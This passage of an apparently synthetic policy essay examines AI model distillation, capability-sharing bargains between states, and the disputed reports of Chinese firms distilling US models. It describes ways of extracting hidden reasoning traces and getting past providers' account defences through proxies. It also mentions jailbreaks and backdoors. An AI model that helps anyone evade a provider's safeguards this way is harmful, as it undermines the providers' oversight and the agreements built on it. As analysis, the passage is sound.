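# Distillation from supplied AI models and the capability lag of recipient states

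## What distillation is and what a supplied model exposes

Distillation means training one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). Developers routinely do this with their own systems, mostly to get a small, cheap model that performs nearly as well as a large, expensive one. But anyone who can query a model and keep the answers can do much the same, whether or not its owner agrees.

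This creates a difficulty for some AI governance proposals, which would give a state access to advanced models built by others if it agrees not to build such models itself. The access compensates the state, but the models' answers are also good training material. A state could accept the bargain, collect answers for a year or two, and end up with much of the capability it had agreed not to develop (the forgone capability).

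The supplier in such a bargain is the state or company that provides access to a model, and the recipient state receives it. The supplied model would probably not be the best in existence, and the supply lag is the number of months it is behind the best. The domestic lag is the same measure for the best model the recipient has trained itself. Distillation matters to the bargain to the extent that it shortens the domestic lag. No such bargain appears to be in force.

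### Teacher and student

The term "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). Large models, and averages of many models, were accurate but too slow to serve to millions of users, so the researchers wanted to transfer what these had learned into one small model. They noticed that a trained classifier gives a probability to every possible answer, and that the probabilities of the wrong answers are informative. A picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that chance is far larger than its chance of being mistaken for a carrot. The label "BMW" alone doesn't include this information.

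A network first computes a raw score $z_i$ (a logit) for each possible answer $i$, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. At that setting a confident teacher puts nearly all the probability on one answer, and the rest are too small to affect training. Raising $T$ spreads the probability out and brings the small differences back into view. The student trains at the same raised temperature, on a weighted sum of two terms:

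$$L = \alpha\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i^{(T)}\log q_i^{(T)}\Big) + (1-\alpha)\Big(-\log q_y^{(1)}\Big)$$

The $p_i$ are the teacher's probabilities, the $q_i$ are the student's, $y$ is the correct answer and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The left-hand term is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, and the right-hand term shrinks as the student gives the correct answer a higher probability. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a much lower weight on the right-hand term. Raising the temperature shrinks the teacher's influence on the student in proportion to $1/T^2$, and the factor $T^2$ cancels this out.

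On a standard test of handwritten digits, a small "student" network trained in the ordinary way made 146 errors. It made 74 when it was also trained to match the softened probabilities of a larger "teacher" network, which made 67. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training material. After they adjusted one number in the student, its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. These networks are tiny by present standards, and the researchers owned the teacher and could read all its scores, so the figures do not apply to a state that queries a commercial system. The experiments do show that a teacher's probabilities can pass on things that the student's examples do not contain.

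A language model is a classifier as well. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), so the same loss works token by token if the trainer can see the probabilities. An outsider usually sees only the text, and then trains the student on that text as on any other:

$$L = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the teacher's answer and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it.

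Training a student on the teacher's text pushes it towards the same target as training it on the teacher's probabilities, but with more noise. The teacher writes an answer by drawing each token from its own probabilities. If token $i$ has probability $p_i$, the average of $-\log q_i$ over many draws is $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, which is the probability-matching term at a temperature of 1. This fails if the provider edits the answers or always returns the likeliest token. Hinton and colleagues similarly observe that softened probabilities carry more information per example, so the student can learn from less data. A supplier who hides the probabilities therefore increases the number of answers a recipient has to collect, but does not prevent distillation.

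Developers first pre-train a model in a very large run on broad data, then post-train it to shape skills such as reasoning, coding and tool use. Outsiders mostly use a teacher's answers in post-training, so the recipient needs a pre-trained model to start from. It need not make one, because it can use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) observes that most of the world can already use free models near the frontier.

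The reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model produces while working towards an answer, is often the most useful text to a student model because it contains the method as well as the result. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, says that companies typically hide the full trace from users, and lists ways round this. A user can ask the model to write out its steps, give it a draft chain of reasoning to correct, or have it grade other answers and explain its criteria. Grading also allows stronger forms of distillation, in which the teacher corrects the student's own attempts. The Forum's members sell these models and have an interest in presenting the practice as a threat, but its account of the methods is not in dispute. The brief calls distillation against the owner's terms "adversarial", though "unauthorised"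 is more neutral.

### The bargain

Few states could build a frontier model. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%, and concludes that states without frontier models must choose between dependency and weakness. Under an access bargain, these states would still be dependent, but on agreed terms.

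Proposals differ over who would supply the models. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies do so. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home and help keep high-risk systems away from non-members. In return, they could choose among subsidised access to deployed models, computing capacity reserved for running them, help with local adaptation, and cash. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an international body, a Frontier AI Collaborative, that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) makes the most far-reaching proposal. A treaty would bind many states to a moratorium, a selected group would do the most advanced research, and the members would share the benefits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes supplying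 chips instead of models. Only states that submit to safeguards could buy the most advanced AI chips in quantity, an arrangement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

It is less clear what the recipient would give up. Under O'Keefe's scheme, it accepts safety rules and may still develop AI within them. Dennis and colleagues describe the exchange of access for restraint most plainly, in a passage on arms races. Leading states would promise a share of the benefits so that others do not pursue risky development of their own, and a recipient that believed the promise might gain more by cutting its AI investment than by racing. Neither they nor O'Keefe specifies a capability level that the recipient must stay below, which a bargain based on the gap between the supplied model and the forgone capability would need.

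There are several reasons to expect the supplied model to lag. Dennis and colleagues note that companies profit from exclusive access to their best systems and that governments may want to withhold capabilities that affect national security. They also cite models of competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap so far that a lagging state decides to race after all. Recipients have noticed these incentives, or will notice them. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) reject a simple promise between rivals to share frontier models because nothing would stop a state from secretly building a better one and handing over "an inferior version". They propose that the two countries run one laboratory together.

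The main works in this literature do not discuss distillation. Neither Dennis and colleagues nor Goldstein and Salib mention it. Dennis and colleagues do consider a condition against developing competing models, but as a burden that might stunt the recipient's own industry. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* comes closer, noting that companies may restrict access to their models "to prevent model imitation", but it presents imitation as an obstacle to sharing that the Collaborative would help to overcome.

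O'Keefe argues that shared benefits must be "robust to their defection", meaning that a recipient should not be able to leave the agreement and keep the shared assets. His examples are computing hardware and model weights (the trained parameters). This is the right test, and although he does not apply it to distillation, it should also cover a model's saved answers. A supplier can quickly shut off access to a model, but it cannot take back the saved answers or a student model already trained on them.

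### Four forms of supply

How much a recipient can save depends on how it gets access to the model. Dennis and colleagues distinguish access through applications, an API (an interface that lets software send requests to a model that stays on its provider's machines) and open weights. A state might also ask for a model that runs on machines inside its own territory.

| Form of supply | Does the supplier see the traffic? | Reasoning traces | Probabilities |
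|---|---|---|---|
| Finished products | Yes, if it runs the service | Hidden or shortened, as the supplier chooses | Not shown |
| API | Yes, every request and answer | The supplier's choice; usually hidden | The supplier's choice |
| Model hosted in the recipient's territory | Only if the terms let it keep or receive logs | On local machines; hidden only while the seal on them holds | As for traces |
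| Downloadable weights | No | Fully visible | Fully visible |

Finished products, such as a tutoring service or a diagnostic tool for clinics, expose the least about the underlying model. People use them at human speed, and a narrow product reveals only a narrow range of skills. A general chat assistant exposes much more, because a script can send it prompts as easily as a person can. Finished products also give a state the least in return for its restraint, because its own companies cannot build on them.

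An API is made for software, so a recipient can send very large numbers of requests without doing anything unusual. The supplier decides whether to return probabilities and how much reasoning to show, and it can slow or stop the responses. It also has a full record of the requests and responses, but not of their purpose. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that each of the methods it describes has harmless uses, and a state that runs its schools and tax offices on the supplied model would produce a great deal of harmless traffic.

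Recipients have a serious reason to want the model in their own country. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary directed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and that the company cut off every customer to be sure of complying. A government that had given up its own development in return for that access would have had nothing to fall back on. The episode also gives a state reason to distil a supplied model as insurance, even if it entered the bargain in good faith.

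Local hosting lessens that danger but weakens the supplier's position. A government that processes health or police records on the machines is unlikely to agree to send logs abroad. The reasoning traces, probabilities and weights are all on hardware in the recipient's jurisdiction, so only the seal on the machines keeps them secret. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes making models harder to steal with secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip that its operator cannot read. It notes, however, that these are less common on the most advanced AI chips than on ordinary ones. If the seal fails, the recipient gets the weights, which is a larger loss to the supplier than any amount of distillation.

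Distillation matters little when the recipient can download the model's weights. The recipient can then copy the model without limit and continue training it directly, so distillation is only a convenience for making smaller versions or moving skills into a model of the recipient's own design. The supplier cannot see what the recipient does with the model or withdraw it. Distillation is therefore chiefly a problem for forms of supply that keep the weights out of the recipient's hands, and most of all for the API, which allows bulk access while leaving the supplier some real control.

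### How far the Chinese case carries over

Most of the evidence on distillation against a supplier's wishes concerns Chinese developers, whom US companies accuse of training on their models' outputs in bulk. Like a recipient state, these developers had outputs but not weights, and they worked in a country with strong strategic reasons to catch up. But they were not parties to any bargain, and while some of the differences suggest that a recipient state would gain more from distillation than they did, others suggest it would gain less.

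Developers in China had no lawful access to the models. Dennis and colleagues record that in January 2025 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all excluded China from both their websites and their APIs. Anyone collecting outputs there had to use intermediaries or disguised accounts and could lose access at any time. A recipient state would have an official allocation, possibly a subsidised one, so in this respect the Chinese record probably understates how much material a recipient could gather.

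Dennis and colleagues, however, name China as one of only two countries that clearly host frontier developers. According to the Forum's brief, a student model's quality depends partly on the computing power available to train it. A state that has never trained a large model would get much less from the same answers than an established Chinese laboratory would.

China had also not promised to refrain from building models, so its companies could release theirs openly, win customers with them and learn from the response. A state that had made that promise would have to hide its distilled model or explain it away, and it would earn little from a hidden model. Distilling would also put its agreed access to the supplied model at risk, whereas a customer barred from the supplied model has no such access to lose.

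Many plausible recipients fall between China and a state with no AI industry. RUSI lists national or regional language models in Latin America, Southeast Asia, South Asia and the Middle East, and notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The United Arab Emirates is a harder case. Dennis and colleagues say its companies are pursuing frontier capabilities, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists it as a large importer of advanced chips. Under a bargain, a state like that would have both official access and real training capacity, a combination not found in the Chinese case.

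## The case that distillation is closing the lead

US security agencies, American AI developers and several Washington research groups argue that Chinese companies owe much of their recent progress to unauthorised distillation. If they are right, an access bargain has a serious flaw, because a recipient state could distil the supplied model without having to disguise its requests.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI state this view most strongly. In their joint advisory of September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, they call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy and say it significantly shortens development and cuts the cost of training a frontier model. Remler and Hayum (2026)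 give the fullest argument in *Adversarial Distillation*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The Frontier Model Forum's brief has the same title.

### Why the outputs would matter so much

In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, a Jamestown Foundation article, Cheung (2026) calls step-by-step reasoning the most expensive capability to build and the one on which US laboratories lead most clearly. A company that collects a model's reasoning traces gets much of that capability without repeating the experiments behind it.

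Remler and Hayum describe four uses for a teacher's answers. A developer can have the teacher write new training examples, extract its reasoning traces, use it to filter errors from existing data, or have it grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards a model for solving problems. Grading becomes more valuable as the problems get harder, because fewer models can do it well. For example, only a very capable model can judge whether a large program has kept all its features after conversion to another programming language. A developer without a model that good has no easy way to train on such tasks unless it can use one through an API.

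The gains may also compound. A model that has imitated good solutions can solve more problems in reinforcement learning, so it learns more from them, and its improved answers can go into the next pre-training run. Other developers can then distil from the improved student, which is easy if its weights are open. If a supplier has several recipient states, all of them could use one state's student model.

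US export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, but a company that distills an American model uses the supplier's chips to generate training data and keeps its own for training. Remler and Hayum note that the Commerce Department does not treat a response sent through an API as a controlled item, and Osmonbekov (2026) makes the same point in a report on Anthropic's complaints.

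Anthropic goes further in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), arguing that observers who see rapid Chinese progress wrongly conclude that chip controls have failed, when the progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It adds that extraction at scale itself requires advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation too. These claims are in some tension, because the more chips a company needs to use the extracted answers, the less those answers can make up for a shortage of chips. They are consistent only if distillation lets a developer get more out of each chip but does not remove the need for chips, which is a weaker claim than that distillation undoes the controls. Anthropic's reading of the evidence also favours export controls, which it has long supported.

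### What the companies report

OpenAI was the first to accuse the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distillation. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 at a small fraction of the price, and on 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, as Mok recounts in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. Soon after the release, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft claimed that DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on ChatGPT, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies brief *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). OpenAI said that the two companies had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. If the claim was true, R1 was weaker evidence of cheap independent progress than investors had thought.

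A year later, on 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House Select Committee on China. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of US laboratories and reported "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences (Taipei Times, 2026, citing Bloomberg). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reports that OpenAI tied the activity mostly to China and occasionally to Russia, and said it had persisted despite attempts to stop it. The evidence is activity on OpenAI's own platform, which outsiders cannot inspect. OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek, whose models carry no subscription fee.

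Google published a report on the same day describing one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting reasoning traces, but Remler and Hayum note that it did not explicitly identify who was responsible. Others omitted this caveat when they repeated the claim. That April, Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Chinese companies had carried out the attacks that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported. Mahmood told the House committee that Google had accused Chinese companies. Remler and Hayum themselves write later in their paper that all three developers had attributed campaigns to particular Chinese entities with high confidence.

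Anthropic published the most detailed figures. On 23 February 2026 it reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of generating 28.8 million more.

| Company | Anthropic's claim made in | Exchanges | Accounts | Skills sought, according to Anthropic |
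|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | See MiniMax | Reasoning, grading answers, replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | See MiniMax | Multi-step reasoning and tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | About 24,000 for these three companies together | Coding and tool use |
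| Alibaba | June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | Software engineering, multi-step reasoning, long tasks |

DeepSeek caused most of the public alarm but accounts for under 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's February report. Its requests still fit the argument. Anthropic says that some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out step by step. Others had Claude mark answers against a rubric, as the grader that Remler and Hayum describe would. Such requests produce training data directly, and a modest number of them might be more useful than millions of ordinary questions.

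MiniMax is the best-documented case because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, but Anthropic matched the timing to MiniMax's public product roadmap too. In the other two cases, Anthropic relied on request metadata, which it says it traced to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic published none of the underlying evidence, though it says industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms in some cases.

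Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter of 10 June 2026 to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, ahead of a hearing on AI. A Reuters report carried by Euronext gives the period as 22 April to 5 June, or roughly 640,000 exchanges a day and about 26 a day for each account. A busy person could send that many, so no single account would have looked strange. If Anthropic is right about who was behind the accounts, the operators were well organised. Anthropic called the campaign the largest of its kind yet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, and told the senators that distillation would help China to reach the capabilities of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's advanced model. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

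Other reports repeat these numbers. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another Washington think tank, gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges and roughly 49,000 accounts. It acknowledges that its own figures for the four companies add up to 45.35 million exchanges. The headline total is probably lower because it adds Alibaba's 28.8 million to Anthropic's rounded 16 million for the other three. The difference is too small to matter, but it shows that the total comes from adding up Anthropic's figures, not from a second count.

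SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified the numbers. Toner similarly described the 16 million as interactions that Anthropic "judged to be" distillation attempts. That judgement must have been difficult, because the requests came through resellers and proxy services. Anthropic says that one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, but its report does not explain how it separated the two when counting. Anthropic could also have missed many attempts, since developers see little of the traffic that reaches their models through cloud companies. Remler and Hayum think the true volume is probably far larger than reported.

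Just Security, a law and policy journal, concluded from the February disclosures that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". The evidence supports this conclusion reasonably well, though the agencies reached a stronger one seven months later.

### The joint advisory

The agencies published their advisory on 8 September 2026, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They say these companies have used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. For most of the companies, they list the American models involved and the skills sought. They say Moonshot, for example, used GPT-4o data to train its Kimi K2 model and data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also say MiniMax sought reasoning and software engineering skills for its M2 model, and StepFun sought coding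 skills for Step 4. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports the charge that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by the middle of 2026.

The agencies are more careful about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) rightly points out that being aware of the campaigns is different from directing them. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, also used milder language than the advisory. He spoke of campaigns that "threaten to close the gap", whereas the advisory describes distillation as central to what the companies do.

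The DeepSeek entry has a problem with its dates. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 the company distilled twelve American models to train R1 and V3. Both DeepSeek models were out by late January 2025, and the agencies themselves date R1 to early 2025, but most of the twelve American models did not exist by then. GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, after the period the agencies give, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared in September. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps an entry that reads "GPT-4 Mini" are old enough to have helped train the original R1.

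The agencies may have meant the updated versions that DeepSeek later released under similar names. NIST, the US standards agency, has evaluated two of them, R1-0528 and V3.1. If the agencies meant these, Claude Sonnet 4 and the Gemini 2.5 previews could belong on the list. GPT-5 still hardly fits, because DeepSeek released V3.1 in the same month as GPT-5 came out, as Goldman reported in *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5* (2025), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after V3.1. Either the period or the list is wrong, or the agencies have merged the data for several models into one entry. They do not appear to have explained the dates.

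The error means that most of the list is not evidence about the two models that caused the shock of January 2025. DeepSeek may still have collected data, and OpenAI had made its own accusation long before. The error also weakens the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation. They give no estimate of that cost, and DeepSeek could have used only a few models by then.

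Some of the other entries are also odd. The models that Moonshot is supposed to have distilled include GPT-3, which was years old by mid-2025, and GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can use without a disguised account. The agencies also report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software. That may have broken Anthropic's rules on who may use the tool, but writing software with a model is different from training on its answers.

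How far the advisory confirms the companies' claims depends on where the agencies got their information. One technique they describe, asking a model to narrate the reasoning behind a finished answer, was also reported by Anthropic in February, so some of their material may come from the companies. But they also name two firms that Anthropic did not accuse, StepFun and Z.AI, and list models from four competing American suppliers, no one of which could see the traffic to all four. The agencies therefore probably had wider information, and the advisory deserves more weight than a repetition of Anthropic's figures.

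Their main conclusion still does not follow from it. They reason that the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns show distillation to be the critical core of the companies' development. Scale shows how much material the companies gathered and how badly they wanted it, but whether distillation was the core depends on what else went into the models, including the companies' own data, research and computing power. Companies outside China want such material too. Engadget notes that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs in training its models, and few people would call distillation the core of xAI's strategy on that basis.

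The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the advisory. Its spokesman, Liu Chang, called the accusations a "deliberate attack on China’s development and progress in the AI industry" (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International) reported that Moonshot had also made no statement in July, when a White House official accused it of using Fable to build Kimi K3. Chinese officials responded to that accusation by saying that the country's AI sector had progressed independently, and *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that some researchers complained of a lack of evidence. The companies' silence is hard to interpret, because a company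 that had broken a supplier's terms would have good reason to say nothing, but so might one that saw no benefit in arguing with the NSA.

### Research with military links

Cheung's evidence comes from dozens of Chinese academic and industry papers published between 2024 and 2026, several of them by authors with ties to the armed forces. A team at Xidian University, working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, used OpenAI's InstructGPT to generate eight answers to each question, corrected the weaker ones by hand, and reported a large improvement in its student model. Members of a military unit that may belong to the Rocket Force distilled GPT-3.5 into small models that summarise computer code, and found no significant difference in quality between a student's summaries and GPT-3.5's.

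These papers have an advantage over the companies' figures, since the researchers describe their own work. They show that defence-linked institutions distil American models and publish the results. They are much weaker evidence about the lead, because the teachers were models from 2022 and 2023 and the students were small models that did narrow tasks. Cheung replies that publication runs a year or two behind the research, so the papers show a minimum of what Chinese institutions can do. That is fair, but a minimum does not show how close the best Chinese models have come to the best American ones, or why.

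He also cites a study led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences that used jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, to make Chinese models identify their origins. Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. Distillation would explain these answers, but so would ordinary pre-training on the public internet, which contains a lot of text copied from chatbots. Cheung acknowledges that some of these cases may not have broken a supplier's terms.

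Three of the article's endnotes (9, 10 and 13) do not match the papers described in the text, and they seem to have been mixed up with one another. A more serious problem is that Cheung presents a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to hide distillation from detection. According to its title and Cheung's own endnote, the paper is about federated learning, in which many participants train one model together. It shows how a participant could use distillation to disguise a backdoor, a hidden flaw planted in the shared model, and does not concern copying a supplier's model. Another of the papers, on removing the watermarks that can reveal where a model's training data came from, better supports his claim that some Chinese researchers want to conceal distillation.

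In his summary, Cheung describes distillation as essential to the rise of Chinese models, but in his conclusion he writes more cautiously that its role "is not decisive, but it is problematic".

### From exchanges to capability

Every count so far measures how much was collected. Remler and Hayum try to connect this to capability by converting exchanges into tokens. They use an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges amount to 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that DeepSeek used only 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples for R1's supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates good answers. Remler and Hayum write that the extracted tokens, even split three ways, exceed that figure "by orders of magnitude".

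This overstates the case. A third of Lambert's range is 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or about eight to twenty-one times the size of the R1 set, but Anthropic reported a far from equal split. If tokens were divided in proportion to the exchanges it reported, DeepSeek's share would be between 1.4 billion and 3.6 billion, which is less than the R1 set, while MiniMax's would be some 120 billion to 310 billion, which is far more. The comparison therefore supports Remler and Hayum's point for MiniMax and Moonshot but not for DeepSeek, the company whose training set they used for comparison. It also measures only volume. A company might discard most of what it collected, or use the tokens for grading, where a long exchange yields only a score.

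They also argue from the companies' behaviour. These are skilled firms in a fiercely competitive market, and if distillation were not paying off "it would be a remarkable strategic error". The inference is sound, but it shows only that the answers were worth more than they cost. The answers were cheap, and the agencies describe bulk purchases of shared subscriptions as a way of saving money, so a modest benefit would have justified the effort.

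Remler and Hayum add some circumstantial evidence. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, has written that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation was widespread. China's industry for supplying expert-written training data is also less developed than that of the United States, so Chinese developers must get such data elsewhere. In limited measurements by Epoch AI, distillation improved models on particular benchmarks. Distillation therefore likely helps, but this evidence doesn't show by how much.

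Remler and Hayum acknowledge this. To measure the gain from distillation directly, someone would have to train the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders don't have the starting model or the company's own data, and the distilled data is scattered across several American suppliers. The runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars today, and Epoch AI projects that they would cost more than a billion by 2027.

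Benchmark results cannot establish whether distillation is closing the lead. Chinese models come closer to American ones on scientific reasoning and coding than on abstract puzzles. This would be expected if their developers had distilled the skills that are easiest to extract, but equally if they had concentrated their limited resources on the skills customers pay for. SCSP accepts that convergence does not establish causation, and its chart shows the American lead widening again between January and November 2025, when the agencies say several of the campaigns were under way.

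Remler and Hayum conclude that policymakers should act without waiting for complete information. This is reasonable for a company deciding whether to close fraudulent accounts, since closing them does little harm even if the threat turns out to be small. But a supplier deciding how far behind the frontier a recipient's model should be needs an estimate in months, and their paper does not include one.

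## The case that distillation only helps a follower catch up

Several researchers, along with Chinese developers and officials, think the agencies and companies have overstated the importance of distillation. Few of them deny that Chinese companies train on American models' outputs. They argue that distillation is one of several ordinary techniques, that it saves a follower time and money, and that it cannot by itself take a follower past the model it learns from. The last point would reassure a country that wants to stay ahead of China. It should reassure a supplier much less, because a recipient state can break its promise by reaching the forgone capability, even if it never overtakes anyone.

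### How much the reported exchanges could add

Nathan Lambert, whose token estimate Remler and Hayum used, responded to Anthropic's February report almost immediately in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects. He has helped build the Olmo family of open models, partly with data from other developers' models, so he knows distillation well and has an interest in keeping it respectable.

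Lambert thought the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek were too few for more than an experiment, probably by a small team that most of the company knew nothing about, and would have a negligible effect on its next model. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax and Moonshot had allegedly collected at least seven times as many tokens as Olmo 3's set of worked examples, which held 20 billion. He thought that much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. But he added that collecting answers is the easy part. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher's outputs make the student worse, and they cannot always tell in advance which teachers' outputs will.

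Later figures weaken the argument from small volumes. At Lambert's rate, the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba four months later would come to roughly 290 billion to 720 billion tokens. Even DeepSeek's share, at the top of its estimated range, comes close to the roughly 4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. Lambert's argument about what DeepSeek asked for is stronger, because some of its requests were for grades and for replies to politically sensitive questions, which would do little for a model's general ability.

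### Which stage of training benefits

Lambert's more important argument, in *How distillation is used today*, is that a teacher's answers matter mainly in supervised fine-tuning, early in post-training. They are most useful when a developer enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead. The developer then has to do a great deal of reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. Another developer's model cannot supply those attempts, and producing them takes most of the computing power. Lambert thinks distillation's share of a model's final performance has shrunk as reinforcement learning's share has grown.

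Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable because developers can use the strongest American models to grade their student models' attempts, a use that Remler and Hayum also emphasise. Lambert and Brand, in *Open models recap*, a podcast from July 2026, reply that this would cost far too much. A large run involves tens of millions of attempts, and frontier models are expensive and slow. A smaller grader, tuned by the developer for the task and run beside the training chips, might do just as well.

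This is a good objection to the idea that Chinese companies have Claude grade every attempt, but it is weaker against cheaper arrangements. A company could send out only the hardest cases, or collect enough grades from American models to train its own grader. Lambert himself suspects that DeepSeek used its requests to start off an internal model. The price would also matter less to a recipient state with a subsidised allocation.

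Lambert also observes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Open researchers still build their leading set of reasoning examples on QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small model. Many have tried and failed to do better with newer models, and nobody knows why. If this holds generally, Chinese companies need the latest American models less than Washington assumes. But it also means that an older model from a supplier could be almost as useful a source of training data as a newer one.

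### What a shortage of computing power leaves

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) approaches the question through computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, combined. A developer in the position of MiniMax or Zhipu can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the leaders' outputs. Epoch judges each option by whether it helps the follower more than the leader, because equal gains would leave a tenfold gap unchanged.

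A follower cannot expect to overtake the leaders by inventing better methods, because experiments also need chips and the richest companies can hire the best people. Copying methods would not help it much more, because leaders copy followers too, especially those that publish their work. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

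Distillation does help a follower more than a leader, at least partly. A leader also distils its own models, including unreleased ones, but it had to pay to develop them first, and the follower avoids that expense. The common reply that leaders can use the same shortcuts is therefore weaker for distillation than for the other two methods, and Epoch does not claim otherwise. It guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing power "several times" without closing it. If distillation made a follower's computing power go four times as far, for instance, the leader would still have an effective advantage of two and a half times.

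Epoch calls this estimate a weak guess and the evidence for it patchy. It also says a developer who wants only one narrow skill could save far more. This matters because a treaty might ban a specific capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and permit the rest. The estimate for broad ability would then be too low.

### Other sources of Chinese progress

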